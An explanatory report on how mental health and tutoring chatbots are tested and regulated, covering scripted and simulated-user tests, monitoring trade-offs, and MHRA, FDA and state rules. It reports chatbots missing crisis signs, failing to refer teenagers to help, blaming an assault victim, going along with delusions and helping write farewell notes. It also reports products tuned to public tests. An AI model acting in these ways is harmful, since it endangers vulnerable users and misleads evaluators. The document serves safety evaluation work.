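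OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes "safety summaries", which help ChatGPT recognise warning signs that build up slowly. These are short notes about earlier signs of danger that the software keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious concern. A question about medicines might look harmless by itself but alarming after last week's conversation. In long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, safe replies rose by 50%, and in tests that covered several conversations they rose by 39%. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so readers can't tell how many unsafe replies remain. Some memory can therefore protect users, which complicates the case for limiting it.

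None of these figures measures harm to users. In the earlier example of a user in crisis who sends 300 messages, a chatbot that replies badly to 1% of them has a 95% chance of giving at least one bad reply. If an update cuts the rate by 65%, to 0.35%, that chance falls by only about a third, to 65%. Clinicians worry most about heavy users like this one. The total number of bad replies would also return to its old level if the number of such conversations roughly tripled.

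Good replies may not change outcomes, since a user can read a well-worded message about a helpline and not call. Harm could also fall faster than the number of bad replies, if the update removed the most dangerous ones. Finding out would require tracking what happened to users, which outsiders can't easily do. JCOTS found a lack of independent safety testing and incident reporting for commercial chatbots, and little evidence that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population. It still recommended legislation, partly because voluntary commitments had done little to prevent harm from social media.

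## How are chatbots tested for these risks?

Over-reliance depends on the user as well as the model, so testing only a chatbot's replies can't measure it. Most tests still cover only replies, because they are cheap and a company can repeat them with each new model. The main methods, roughly from weakest to strongest, are single scripted questions, longer conversations with simulated users, expert review of real conversations, trials with people, and monitoring after release.

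### Single questions

In the simplest tests, researchers send a chatbot a fixed message and judge the reply. A team at RAND, an American research institute, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Clinicians had sorted the questions into five levels of risk. The chatbots generally did well on the riskiest and least risky questions, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* (2025).

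The questions in between are harder to score. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models and with Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI, where most of the team work. GPT-5.2 answered 66% of the medium-risk questions directly and Ash answered 18%. Ash's lower rate doesn't necessarily make it safer, because in one of those questions a person with suicidal thoughts asked for advice, and a direct answer might be what they need. Ash also answered only 5% of the very low-risk questions directly, compared with 100% for GPT-5.2.

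*Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and four of Meta's Llama models against standards from therapists' guidelines. In the first experiment, the models read 72 short descriptions of people with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or only everyday troubles, then answered 14 questions about each person, such as whether the model would work closely with them. The largest Llama model gave stigmatising answers 75% of the time and GPT-4o 38%, but no model did so about people with only everyday troubles. The researchers accept that such answers may not predict how a model treats a user who is ill.

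The second experiment was closer to therapy. A psychiatrist wrote ten messages, two for each of five symptoms: suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations, mania and obsessive-compulsive behaviour. Each message had one yes-or-no question for judging whether a reply was appropriate. GPT-4o did most of the marking. On 100 replies that two members of the team also marked, agreement was 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what would be expected by chance.

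No model replied appropriately more than 80% of the time, whereas 16 human therapists did so 93% of the time. The models did worst with delusions. When a user claimed to be dead, none of them said the user was alive. Five commercial therapy chatbots replied appropriately about half the time, though each answered just ten messages. All these models are now out of date. Moore and colleagues also say their experiments cover only part of a therapist's work and should not serve as a benchmark.

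HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a much larger test of health advice. It contains 5,000 conversations, and the chatbot writes the next reply in each. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of research, explains that OpenAI developed it with 262 doctors from 60 countries, who wrote the marking criteria. Another model, GPT-4.1, marks the replies, and OpenAI found that it agreed with doctors about as well as they agreed with each other. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 60%, nearly double GPT-4o's score. But the score falls by a third if a model answers each conversation several times and only its worst reply counts, and this lower figure matters more to someone who asks about their health every day.

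Tutoring tests work similarly. TutorBench, which the data company Scale AI published in 2025, has nearly 1,500 examples based on secondary school work. Experts wrote the marking criteria and a model applies them. None of the 16 models in the original test scored above 56%. A high score would show that a chatbot can write a good hint, but not that pupils would use it.

### People posing as teenagers

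Coast Reporter's *Study says AI chatbots inconsistent in handling suicide related queries* notes that the RAND team did not test back-and-forth conversations. Ryan Brewster and colleagues did, in a 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open*. They held 75 conversations with 25 chatbots, 15 of them companions, posing as teenagers in three emergencies taken from medical teaching cases. Scimex's *Popular chatbots aren't ready to support teens in crisis* lists the emergencies as suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use.

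The researchers rated the chatbots on appropriateness, empathy, clarity, referral to help, and recognising that the teenager needed a professional. Companion chatbots did worse than general-purpose assistants on all five measures, according to Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*. Even the assistants failed to refer the teenager to help in about 25% of conversations. In the sexual assault scenario, one chatbot suggested that the teenager's own actions had attracted the attention.

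HealthDay's *Companion chatbots have fewer safeguards for teens than general assistant chatbots* (2025) adds that all the assistants had a policy on self-harm, compared with 47% of the companions, and that nine of the 25 chatbots checked users' ages. The 25% figure is a rough estimate because, with ten assistants and three emergencies, it represents only seven or eight conversations. The study did not compare the chatbots with clinicians, and Brewster warned against general conclusions about quality.

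Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media for families, worked with psychiatrists at Stanford's Brainstorm lab on a broader assessment. The assessment, *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), covers ChatGPT running GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta AI. The testers used teenage accounts, except for Claude, which is for adults only. They tried single messages and long conversations across 13 mental health conditions, and judged whether each chatbot recognised that the teenager might be in danger and took reasonable steps to prevent harm.

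The assessment rates the chatbots "unacceptable" for supporting teenagers' mental health and gives no overall score. The chatbots often dealt well with short, explicit statements about suicide. In longer conversations, they missed signs of conditions such as psychosis and eating disorders, or attributed them to physical health problems. This is consistent with OpenAI's admission that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. The assessment's explanation that chatbots process each message "somewhat independently" is doubtful, because the software sends the model the whole conversation every time. The model may instead give too little weight to early details in a long conversation.

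Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes a similar weakness in tests by the company Mpathic, in which leading models handled explicit suicide risk better than subtle signs of an eating disorder. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) reports on more than 3,100 exchanges with five therapy apps, which were frequently no safer than general-purpose chatbots.

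In 2025, Common Sense Media did not test alerts to parents or whether teenagers follow a chatbot's advice to get help. A psychiatrist posing as a 15-year-old can judge whether a reply is safe, but not whether a real 15-year-old would act on it.

### Software that plays the user

People can hold only a limited number of test conversations, so many researchers now have a language model play the user. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a suicide-risk test of this kind, which the American mental health company Spring Health helped to develop. One model plays 100 characters, of whom 90 have a low, medium or high risk of suicide and ten have none. Each character normally has two conversations with the chatbot, and a second model marks the conversations.

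Clinicians wrote the marking scheme. It covers whether the chatbot notices possible risk, asks about it directly, guides the user to human help, is supportive, and is open about its limits as an AI. The marking model answers up to 35 short questions, most of them yes-or-no, starting with those about the most serious failings. Testing one chatbot costs about $220.

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, checked the marking on 90 conversations from an earlier version. Three of Spring Health's clinicians marked each conversation. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their agreement with each other was 0.77, and the marking model's agreement with their majority view was 0.81. These are good results, but when two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". The four marking models the team tried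 also missed 15% to 23% of the failings that clinicians put in the most harmful category.

Belli and colleagues have since tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. They report 20 percentages for each model instead of a total, which preserves detail but makes the models harder to compare. Spring Health publishes a total for its own product. In *How We Measured the Safety of our Mental Health AI*, Gijo Mathew, the company's chief product officer, says that it scored 82 out of 100 and did better than general-purpose chatbots. The product first scored 76, and the company then changed it in response. The changes may well have made it safer, but a company that adjusts its product to a test can raise its score by more than it improves safety. Belli and colleagues warn about this because the test's characters are public and stay the same.

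VERA-MH scores only what the chatbot writes, so a crisis banner or an alert to a trusted contact doesn't count. It is in English and mainly reflects American users. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) describes a test for Singapore, with six characters who use the country's own languages and come from local family backgrounds. A larger gap is that the current version of VERA-MH covers only adults. Spring Health's *Advancing safer AI standards for children and mental health* says that young people need a separate evaluation.

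Simulated users are also too typical. *The Average Patient* (2026) had 17 models fill in questionnaires as if they were psychiatric patients. On a depression questionnaire, models with high scores reported all eight main symptoms at least 99% of the time, while real people with the same total scores often lacked at least one. A chatbot might therefore do well with simulated patients who have every symptom but fail someone who sleeps normally and feels worthless. In simulated interviews, giving the model a real person's symptoms to describe restored half to two thirds of the missing variation.

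In VERA-MH, clinicians found that the simulated users revealed as much or as little as their instructions specified in only 37% of ratings. This matters because users who reveal the least are the hardest to protect. Simulated pupils may be unreliable too. In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), models playing pupils with strong ADHD traits rated themselves at about 30 out of 36, but observers rated them at only 21.

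Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, used anonymised patterns from real ChatGPT and Claude conversations to try to make its simulated users more realistic. In August 2026 it published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 versions of AI systems. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis. But most were still too willing to help with tasks such as writing a farewell note when the user's distress should have been apparent, according to Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026). Some did this in the same reply that urged the user to seek support, so a test that checks only for a helpline number would pass such a reply.

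A simulated user can say it will call a doctor, but this doesn't show whether a real person would. In some tests, the user's messages are written in advance and don't respond to the chatbot. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) tested 15 models with the same 30 messages, one for each day of an imagined month, in which the user becomes more deluded whatever the chatbot replies. Using the same messages makes the comparison between models fair, but the test can't show whether a good reply on day five would have changed what the user wrote on day six.

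### Real conversations

Real conversations show how people describe their problems. With users' consent, Stamatis and colleagues used a model to search 20,000 conversations with Ash for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Psychologists then read conversations that the model had flagged but Ash's own detector had not. They found three mentions of self-harm where the user received no crisis information, but no such cases involving suicide risk.

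The psychologists did not see conversations that both the model and the detector had missed, so the true number of failures could be higher. The result is still far better than Ash's results on published tests. For example, when the team gave Ash deliberately risky prompts about eating disorders, 8% of its replies were harmful. Test prompts are much more extreme than most real messages, and the team tested the model without its separate detector. A test's failure rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often a product fails in use, though it can help compare two products.

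Chat logs contain some evidence about reliance. A user may write that they have taken the tablets, or may come back every night with the same worry. But most people don't report back, so a log that ends after good advice doesn't show whether the person followed it.

### Trials with people

Only a study that follows people can show what they do with a chatbot's answers. In the Oxford-led trial of medical advice, people who used the models did far worse than the models alone. No test of the replies would have revealed this gap. Trials can also compare chatbot users with people who use a search engine or no tool at all.

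Trials are weakest at detecting rare and serious harm. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 10,000, there would be an 82% chance that no one in a trial of 2,000 people would be harmed this way. Researchers also can't ethically give a suicidal teenager a chatbot they suspect is unsafe.

### Monitoring after release

Monitoring can find rare harms because it covers everyone who uses a product. Like incident reports, it can't easily show what caused a harm, and the companies hold the data. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes Stanford researcher Anka Reuel on the companies' usage reports: "there is no independent source to corroborate it". Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, which analyses conversations that users have agreed to share. These users may differ from people who don't want their chats read.

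Companies also monitor conversations to find users who need help immediately. Suppose a million children use a chatbot and 0.15% of them, or 1,500, are in crisis in a given week, which is the rate OpenAI estimates for suicidal planning or intent among all ChatGPT users. A detector that catches 95% of these children and wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500 produces 1,425 true alerts and 9,985 false ones, so only about one alert in eight is real.

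The company can adjust how much evidence the detector needs before it raises an alert. The table uses invented error rates to compare this setting with two others, and assumes staff spend ten minutes on each alert.

| Setting | Children missed | True alerts | False alerts | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.2% | 300 | 1,200 | 1,997 | 533 |
| Middle: catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 75 | 1,425 | 9,985 | 1,902 |
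| Sensitive: catches 99%, wrongly flags 5% | 15 | 1,485 | 49,925 | 8,568 |

The middle setting finds 225 more children than the strict one, and each additional child takes about six staff hours to find. The sensitive setting finds another 60, at about 111 hours each. Six hours is little to spend when a child may die, but staff might protect more children by using the 111 hours to follow up cases they already know about. If the company doesn't hire more staff, the sensitive setting's extra alerts will also delay help for the children whom the middle setting would have found.

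A second check can improve this trade-off. In Ash's detector, a fast model flags any possible sign of danger and a slower one checks it. Suppose a second model reviews the alerts from the middle setting, keeps 95% of the true ones and dismisses 90% of the false ones. Staff would receive about 1,354 true alerts and 1,000 false ones, which would take them 392 hours. The system would miss 146 children, fewer than half as many as the strict setting, and need less staff time. But this works only if the second model can recognise the true alerts, and it will dismiss more of them if both models misread the same kind of message.

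The alerts are easier to manage in a single school. In a school of 1,000 pupils, the detector at its middle setting would raise about 11 alerts a week, of which one or two would be real. A designated safeguarding lead could look into all of them, and would have information about the pupils that isn't available to the detector.

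## How do health regulators assure chatbots used by patients?

However thoroughly a company tests a chatbot, it may have no duty to show anyone the results. Health regulators can demand evidence before patients use a product and order it off the market afterwards, but generally only if the law treats it as a medical device.

### Why similar chatbots get different treatment

In both the UK and the US, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating a disease. Regulators judge this intention mainly from the maker's instructions, labels and advertising. Under the MHRA's 2025 guidance on digital mental health technology, what the software does also matters. An app that only displays a leaflet about depression does too little to be a medical device, but a chatbot that uses a person's answers to choose exercises for treating their depression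 would normally be one.

Suppose two companies build chatbots on the same language model with the same exercises, but one advertises a treatment for mild depression and the other a way to unwind and reflect. The companies' duties differ greatly, even though a user who feels low might have an identical conversation with either chatbot.

| | Sold as a treatment for depression | Sold as a way to unwind |
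|---|---|---|
| Before release | Must meet medical device rules, often with an outside review | No medical review |
| Evidence | Must support the claimed medical benefit | Must not mislead consumers |
| After release | Maker must report serious incidents to the regulator | No such duty under device law |

The same distinction applies to tools for doctors. The MHRA does not regulate software as a device if it only transcribes consultations, summarises them or drafts letters for a clinician to review, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, a health technology news report.

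Users may not keep to a chatbot's stated purpose. Diana Zuckerman, who runs an American health research non-profit, told a US hearing in 2025 that the distinction between wellness tools and mental health devices was flawed, because vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. General-purpose assistants are the extreme case, because people ask them for diagnoses every day even though their makers' terms say they are not for diagnosis. The Medical Republic's opinion piece *Who's accountable when your AI health assistant gets it wrong?* says that OpenAI and Anthropic limit their liability to $100 and Google limits its to $500.

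A chatbot can be a registered medical device without anyone outside the company having checked it. In Great Britain, the maker of a device in the lowest risk class, Class I, can declare that it meets the rules and then register it with the MHRA. Makers of higher-risk devices need a certificate from an independent body. Limbic, the NHS triage chatbot, is in Class IIa, the next class up, so it has been independently checked. A patient who sees "registered medical device" in an app store may not know whether the product was independently checked or only declared compliant by its maker.

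### What the National Commission recommended

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise it on new rules. The Commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people and published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. According to the MHRA's *What the National Commission’s recommendations mean for you* (2026), it concluded that regulation must become more "proportionate, lifecycle-based and system-wide". HTN reports that 73% of respondents to the Commission's call for evidence disagreed that the current rules were enough to ensure safety and performance. Respondents were not a random sample, but the result suggests that the people most involved want change.

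Existing rules suit products that change little after approval, but a chatbot's maker may replace the underlying model several times a year. NEDA's chatbot Tessa started giving diet advice after its supplier added a feature that no trial had tested. The Commission therefore wants monitoring throughout a product's life and a way for the MHRA to authorise planned changes in advance.

MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes a proposal for staged authorisation, which it compares to a learner driver's L-plates. A new product would first run under close supervision and tight limits, and could receive fuller authorisation only after its maker had collected evidence of how it performed with real patients. Patients would get promising products sooner, but the first to use them would do so before the evidence was complete.

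This makes the quality of supervision very important. *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, warns that a "human in the loop" can become superficial when the system has, in practice, already made the decision. A nurse who approves hundreds of chatbot replies in a shift may come to over-rely on the chatbot, just as a patient might.

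The Commission also recommended that the public be able to search for safety information about a particular device, including incidents. It recommended that the MHRA improve the Yellow Card scheme and be able to fine makers that break the law. It found that many makers of AI products declare them as Class I themselves, which leaves regulators knowing little about the risks, and said that some of these products may need more scrutiny before use.

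Most of these measures apply to medical devices, so they wouldn't directly protect someone who asks ChatGPT about chest pain. The recommendation that could matter most for general-purpose chatbots is to update the definition of a medical device to make clearer when the rules cover software. Some of these chatbots might fall within a new definition that took account of how people predictably use a product, but most would stay outside one that still depended on the maker's claims. BACP's *AI has a role to play in improving mental health* (2026) says that much of the report is about physical health, but that it has clear implications for counselling and psychotherapy.

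On 6 October the government accepted all 44 of the National Commission's recommendations. MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) sets out priorities and first steps, but acceptance alone doesn't change the law or makers' duties. The NHS will have to do much of the work. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, which did research for the Commission, said the real test was whether the NHS had the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI safely.

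### The AI in Mental Health Airlock

On 23 November the MHRA and NICE, the body that advises the NHS on which treatments are worth using, opened applications for the AI in Mental Health Airlock. This is a regulatory sandbox, in which companies work with regulators on real products to find out what evidence the rules should require. The MHRA says it will build on the Commission's recommendations and involve clinicians and people with experience of mental illness. The charity Wellcome is funding the Airlock.

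An Airlock could help makers of therapy chatbots work out how much testing to repeat when they change the model, and help NICE judge whether a trial of last year's version applies to this year's. But the Airlock aims to produce lessons for regulators and companies, so a place in it doesn't show that a product is safe. A separate round of the MHRA's main Airlock programme, which opened for applications in October, covers the monitoring of devices after release, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026).

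Patients have to choose products in the meantime. In 2026 the MHRA published advice suggesting that people look at what a digital mental health product claims to do, who it is for and the evidence behind it. This is sensible advice for choosing an app, but less useful to someone in distress who is already using ChatGPT.

### The NHS clinical safety standards

In England, two NHS standards apply to health software whether or not it is a medical device. DCB0129 covers the company that makes the software, and DCB0160 covers the NHS organisation that uses it. The company and the NHS organisation must each appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician with training in managing risk. They must also each keep a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong, and write a safety case, which is an evidence-based argument that the remaining risks are acceptable.

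The two standards date from 2018. NHS England has been reviewing them, but its April 2025 guidance on AI tools that write up consultations still required both. They do not apply to a general-purpose chatbot that a patient uses at home, because no NHS organisation provides it.

Two standards make sense because a chatbot that is safe in one service can be dangerous in another. For example, a trust might put a symptom chatbot on its website at weekends, when nobody is there to answer its alerts. The table shows an invented log entry for a chatbot that an NHS trust offers to patients with new symptoms. The ratings use the NHS's standard categories, in which "major" includes the death of one patient.

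| Part of the log | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Patient delays urgent care after reassurance |
| Causes | Patient omits a warning sign; chatbot reassures before asking; chatbot underrates a worsening illness |
| Severity | Major: death or permanent disability |
| Likelihood before controls | Medium |
| Risk before controls | 3 out of 5 |
| Supplier's controls | Ask about warning signs before reassuring; say when to call 999; retest after every model change |
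| Trust's controls | A nurse calls back patients with uncertain symptoms within an hour; staff review a sample of chats weekly |
| Likelihood after controls | Low |
| Remaining risk | 3 out of 5 |
| Owners | Supplier's safety officer for the software; trust's safety officer for call-backs and reviews |

The controls reduce the likelihood of harm from medium to low, but the risk score stays at 3 because the standard NHS scoring grid gives a major harm the same score at either likelihood. A risk of 3 is acceptable only if reducing it further is impractical, so the safety officers have to consider further controls before accepting it. They could have the chatbot refuse to reassure anyone, but then many people with colds would go to hospital, and people with real emergencies might wait longer.

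A numerical estimate is more informative than the score. Suppose the chatbot has 100,000 conversations a year, and 500 of them involve an emergency. If it wrongly reassures 10% of those patients, and half of them delay, 25 people a year will delay urgent care. If one in 25 of these dies or is left disabled, that is one person a year. Now suppose the supplier's controls cut the share of patients wrongly reassured to 4%, and the trust's controls cut the share of those who then delay to 30%. Six people a year will delay, and one will die or be left disabled about every four years.

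These figures are invented, but they show what evidence the supplier and the trust each need. The supplier can test the chatbot's replies to estimate how often it wrongly reassures people. The trust has to follow patients up to find out how many delay seeking care, because the same reply may send one patient to hospital and leave another at home. A hazard log based only on tests of the chatbot would therefore contain only a guess about the most important step, whether patients delay.

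### What the FDA's advisers wanted to see

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled medical devices by November 2025, but none that used generative AI for a mental health condition. On 6 November it asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee how it should evaluate such a device. The committee's chair said the meeting was not about general-purpose chatbots. The FDA doesn't have to follow the committee's advice.

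The FDA described an imaginary product to focus the discussion. In its example, a doctor has diagnosed a patient with major depression, and stress is making the patient tearful. The patient keeps refusing therapy but is willing to try software. The doctor prescribes a chatbot, built on a language model, that imitates a conversation with a therapist. The patient uses it alone at home. The chatbot is for adults aged 22 and over who are not in therapy.

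The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) reports that committee members thought such a product could reach people sooner, especially in rural areas. They wanted a doctor to examine the patient first, since drugs or a metabolic illness can cause psychiatric symptoms, and to agree a plan in case the patient got worse. They also suggested a button that would connect the patient to further help with one tap.

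The committee asked for more evidence than most trials have provided. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), members wanted trials to use a stronger comparison than the waiting list used in the Therabot trial, and to place few restrictions on who could take part. They also wanted researchers to measure how well patients functioned in daily life and how often the software missed a danger sign. Craven's *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel* (2025) reports that the psychiatrist John Torous thought makers should have to show that their chatbots don't lead to the worst outcomes.

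Testing could begin with a clinician watching, with less supervision as evidence built up. Wayne Goodman, another psychiatrist on the committee, wanted regular reports on any patient he had prescribed a chatbot. In a case like Adam Raine's, such reports could have reached someone able to act.

### Overuse and attachment

The committee thought the label should warn against overuse and say that the chatbot is not a human therapist. It also thought the maker should track how much people use the chatbot after release and watch for signs of overuse. No trial has established a safe daily limit on time with a therapy chatbot, equivalent to the maximum dose that drug makers must state.

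Members also worried that patients would form unhealthy attachments to the software because it seemed human. Nicholas Jacobson, who runs the Therabot laboratory, told them that they should expect a bond, and that a well-designed product should direct it towards treatment and away from companionship. He said Therabot constantly signals that it is a tool. Thomas Maddox, a committee member, replied that reminders alone can't stop people from deferring to a machine, and that regulators may need to limit what such systems are allowed to do.

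This disagreement matters for how a regulator writes its rules. A reminder is easy to require and check. A limit on what a chatbot may do, such as a ban on advising patients to stop a medicine, would protect patients who ignore reminders, but it would also block some good advice.

### Over-the-counter products and children

The FDA then asked about three versions that patients could buy without a prescription. In the first, a doctor would already have diagnosed the depression. In the second, the chatbot would diagnose it, and in the third, the chatbot would diagnose and treat several conditions related to sadness. The committee thought the risk rose with each version, and would consider even the first only for mild depression.

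Ray Dorsey, a neurologist on the committee, wanted years of safety data on thousands of people before any such sale, because hundreds of thousands might use the product. His caution is justified because even if 3,000 people use a chatbot in a trial and none is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could plausibly be as high as one in 1,000. That would be 300 people among 300,000 users.

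The committee was most cautious about patients aged 21 and under, whom the FDA counts as children and adolescents here. Its chair, Ami Bhatt, said, "Our committee is so concerned that we don't know what to say." Members saw a benefit for teenagers who can't see a therapist because of stigma or a parent's objections. But they wanted large trials run by specialists, separate designs for different ages, limits on screen time and continuous oversight by a clinician. They were very uncomfortable with any chatbot that a child could use without a clinician.

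Some teenagers may want a chatbot because their parents would block other help, so involving the family could exclude those who would benefit most. The committee also suggested that a prescribing doctor could receive the chatbot's data instead. That protects the teenager's access only where the law lets them see a doctor without a parent's consent.

### The FDA's 2026 discussion paper

In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on how it might regulate such devices. The paper contains 26 questions and states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't propose a change of policy.

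The FDA's discussion paper suggests judging risk on two scales. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) explains that the first scale measures how independently the software acts, from giving general information, through telling someone what to do, to taking action with or without supervision. The second measures how much harm a wrong output could do. A chatbot that explains what cholesterol is would score low on both. One that tells a patient with chest pain whether to go to hospital would score about halfway up the first and high on the second.

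Over-reliance makes the first scale harder to apply because people can treat information as instructions. Most people in AISI's study said they had followed GPT-4o's advice. The FDA seems aware of this. Software for patients may need tighter controls than software for clinicians because patients are less able to spot errors, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

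The FDA is also considering testing such devices for competence, somewhat as medical authorities assess doctors, according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). Patricia Areán, a clinical psychologist, had suggested a similar assessment at the 2025 meeting, including a review of transcripts or simulated interviews. An examiner can assume that a doctor who manages one asthma attack well will probably manage a similar one well. That assumption is less safe for a chatbot because its advice can change with the wording of a case, as it did when researchers rewrote triage cases in a patient's own words.

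A company that builds a therapy chatbot often knows little about the underlying model, which it rents from a larger company. Another of the paper's ideas is to let the larger company give the FDA confidential information about the model for use in reviewing products built on it. Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026) compares this to how the maker of a gel capsule can tell the FDA what is in the capsule without telling the drug company. The scheme would be voluntary, so it would work only if the large AI companies saw a benefit in taking part.

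The FDA's paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two scales but warns that a framework misjudged in either direction could delay patients' access or discourage investment. The Chamber, which represents AI developers among other businesses, also wants the FDA to leave alone software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device, which would keep most of the chatbots people use outside the framework. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* says that some of the paper's ideas for monitoring products after release may need new legal powers.

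The FDA has been trying a lighter approach in a pilot called TEMPO, announced in December 2025. The pilot is linked to a scheme in which Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, pays for technology that improves chronic conditions, including depression and anxiety. The FDA can let selected makers supply certain digital devices before it has authorised them, while they collect data on how patients do. It planned to choose up to about ten makers in each of four clinical areas. Like the British idea of L-plates, this gives patients earlier access in return for closer monitoring. Patients who join should understand that they are helping to produce evidence they can't yet rely on.

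### State laws on AI therapy

While the FDA consults, some American states have used their powers to regulate professions and protect consumers. Three states passed laws on AI and mental health care in 2025.

| State | Main rule | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy; AI may not make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with clients | $10,000 per violation |
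| Nevada | Companies may not offer AI as a provider of mental health care or claim that it can provide such care | $15,000 per violation |
| Utah | Mental health chatbots must say they are AI, may not sell users' health data and face limits on advertising | $2,500 per violation |

Therapists in Illinois can still use AI for administration and for some supporting tasks that they review. Nevada's law also bars schools from using AI to do the mental health work of a counsellor, psychologist or social worker. Utah permits therapy chatbots and gives makers some legal protection if they document their safety measures and involve licensed professionals in development.

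Laws in Illinois and Nevada give the clearest protection against software that poses as a therapist. William Agnew and Desmond Ong, two researchers who spoke at the FDA's meeting, said that many chatbots falsely claim to be licensed therapists. But these laws have much the same weakness as device law, because a company may be able to avoid them by describing its product as self-help or general conversation. Illinois exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to offer therapy. The Illinois law also has no obvious exception for chatbots that the FDA has authorised, so a product with good trial results might remain unavailable there.

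### Do strict rules push people towards riskier chatbots?

If Illinois stops a company from offering a therapy chatbot, a depressed person there can still use ChatGPT. OpenAI says 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week, according to Digital Health Insights. In Mental Health UK's poll, most people who had used a chatbot for their mental health had used a general-purpose one. Critics conclude that strict rules penalise companies that declare a medical purpose and test for it, and leave users with products that aren't subject to those rules.

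Jacobson made a version of this argument to the FDA's committee, warning against limiting therapy chatbots to a single diagnosis or to prescription use, partly because so many people already use unregulated language models. He develops a therapy chatbot, so he has an interest in the outcome, but his point about existing use is sound. Nobody appears to have measured how many people in Illinois moved to a general-purpose chatbot after the law passed.

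It is also uncertain how much worse off users would be with ChatGPT than with a therapy chatbot. In the small trial by Kuta and colleagues, ChatGPT did about as well as a therapy chatbot over three weeks. Users' main loss would probably be the human support behind a product such as Therabot or Kai. A therapy app without such support may offer little that ChatGPT doesn't, so the argument against strict rules is strongest for products that come with staff who can step in.

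Critics of light rules worry that products will reach patients before anyone knows whether they work. Michael Abrams, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told the committee that the FDA had previously cleared digital devices on limited evidence and too often approved products before looking for problems. He also pointed out that a company can use an authorisation as a defence against patients who say they were harmed. An approval based on limited evidence could therefore be worse for patients than none, because they would trust the product more and have less chance of compensation.

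Both objections can be right, because they concern different products. Demanding more proof from the makers of therapy chatbots does nothing about ChatGPT, and making therapy chatbots easier to approve doesn't show that they work. Staged authorisation answers part of each objection if somebody has the time to monitor the early patients and the power to stop the rollout. Zuckerman doubted that an understaffed FDA could do this for products that change so often. Leo Anthony Celi and a colleague at MIT suggested sharing the work by requiring makers to let independent researchers test their models. These researchers could repeat simulated crises after every update, but they would still need clinics to tell them what happened to the patients.

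## How do education authorities assure chatbots used by pupils?

A school in England can give its pupils a chatbot that no regulator has examined. The Department for Education (DfE) instead tells suppliers what it expects in its *Generative AI: product safety standards*. It first published the standards in January 2025 and added sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation on 19 January 2026.

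In a written answer copied in Parallel Parliament's *Schools* (2026), the education minister Olivia Bailey describes the standards as safeguards that developers "must meet". But they are guidance and carry no penalties of their own. A supplier that ignores a standard breaks the law only if it also breaks another rule, such as data protection law.

### What a product should do

A supplier should first state what its product is for, including the subject, the age of the pupils and whether it is for those with special educational needs. The most important detail is whether pupils or only teachers will use the product, because this determines which standards apply. The standards on security, data, copyright, testing, governance and manipulation apply to both kinds of product, while those on filtering, monitoring, thinking, emotional development and mental health apply only to products for pupils.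 A supplier that adds a feature should review the stated purpose, which nobody seems to have done when the eating disorder chatbot Tessa gained generative AI.

The rules on thinking call for a product like the guarded tutor in the Turkish experiment. It should begin with hints, ask the pupil to try a step or explain what she understands, and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. Switching to a mode that gives answers more freely should take some effort or need a teacher's approval. The product should also report to teachers how often pupils ask it to do their thinking. Signs of this include pasting text into an answer box and accepting a suggestion that fills in most of the answer.

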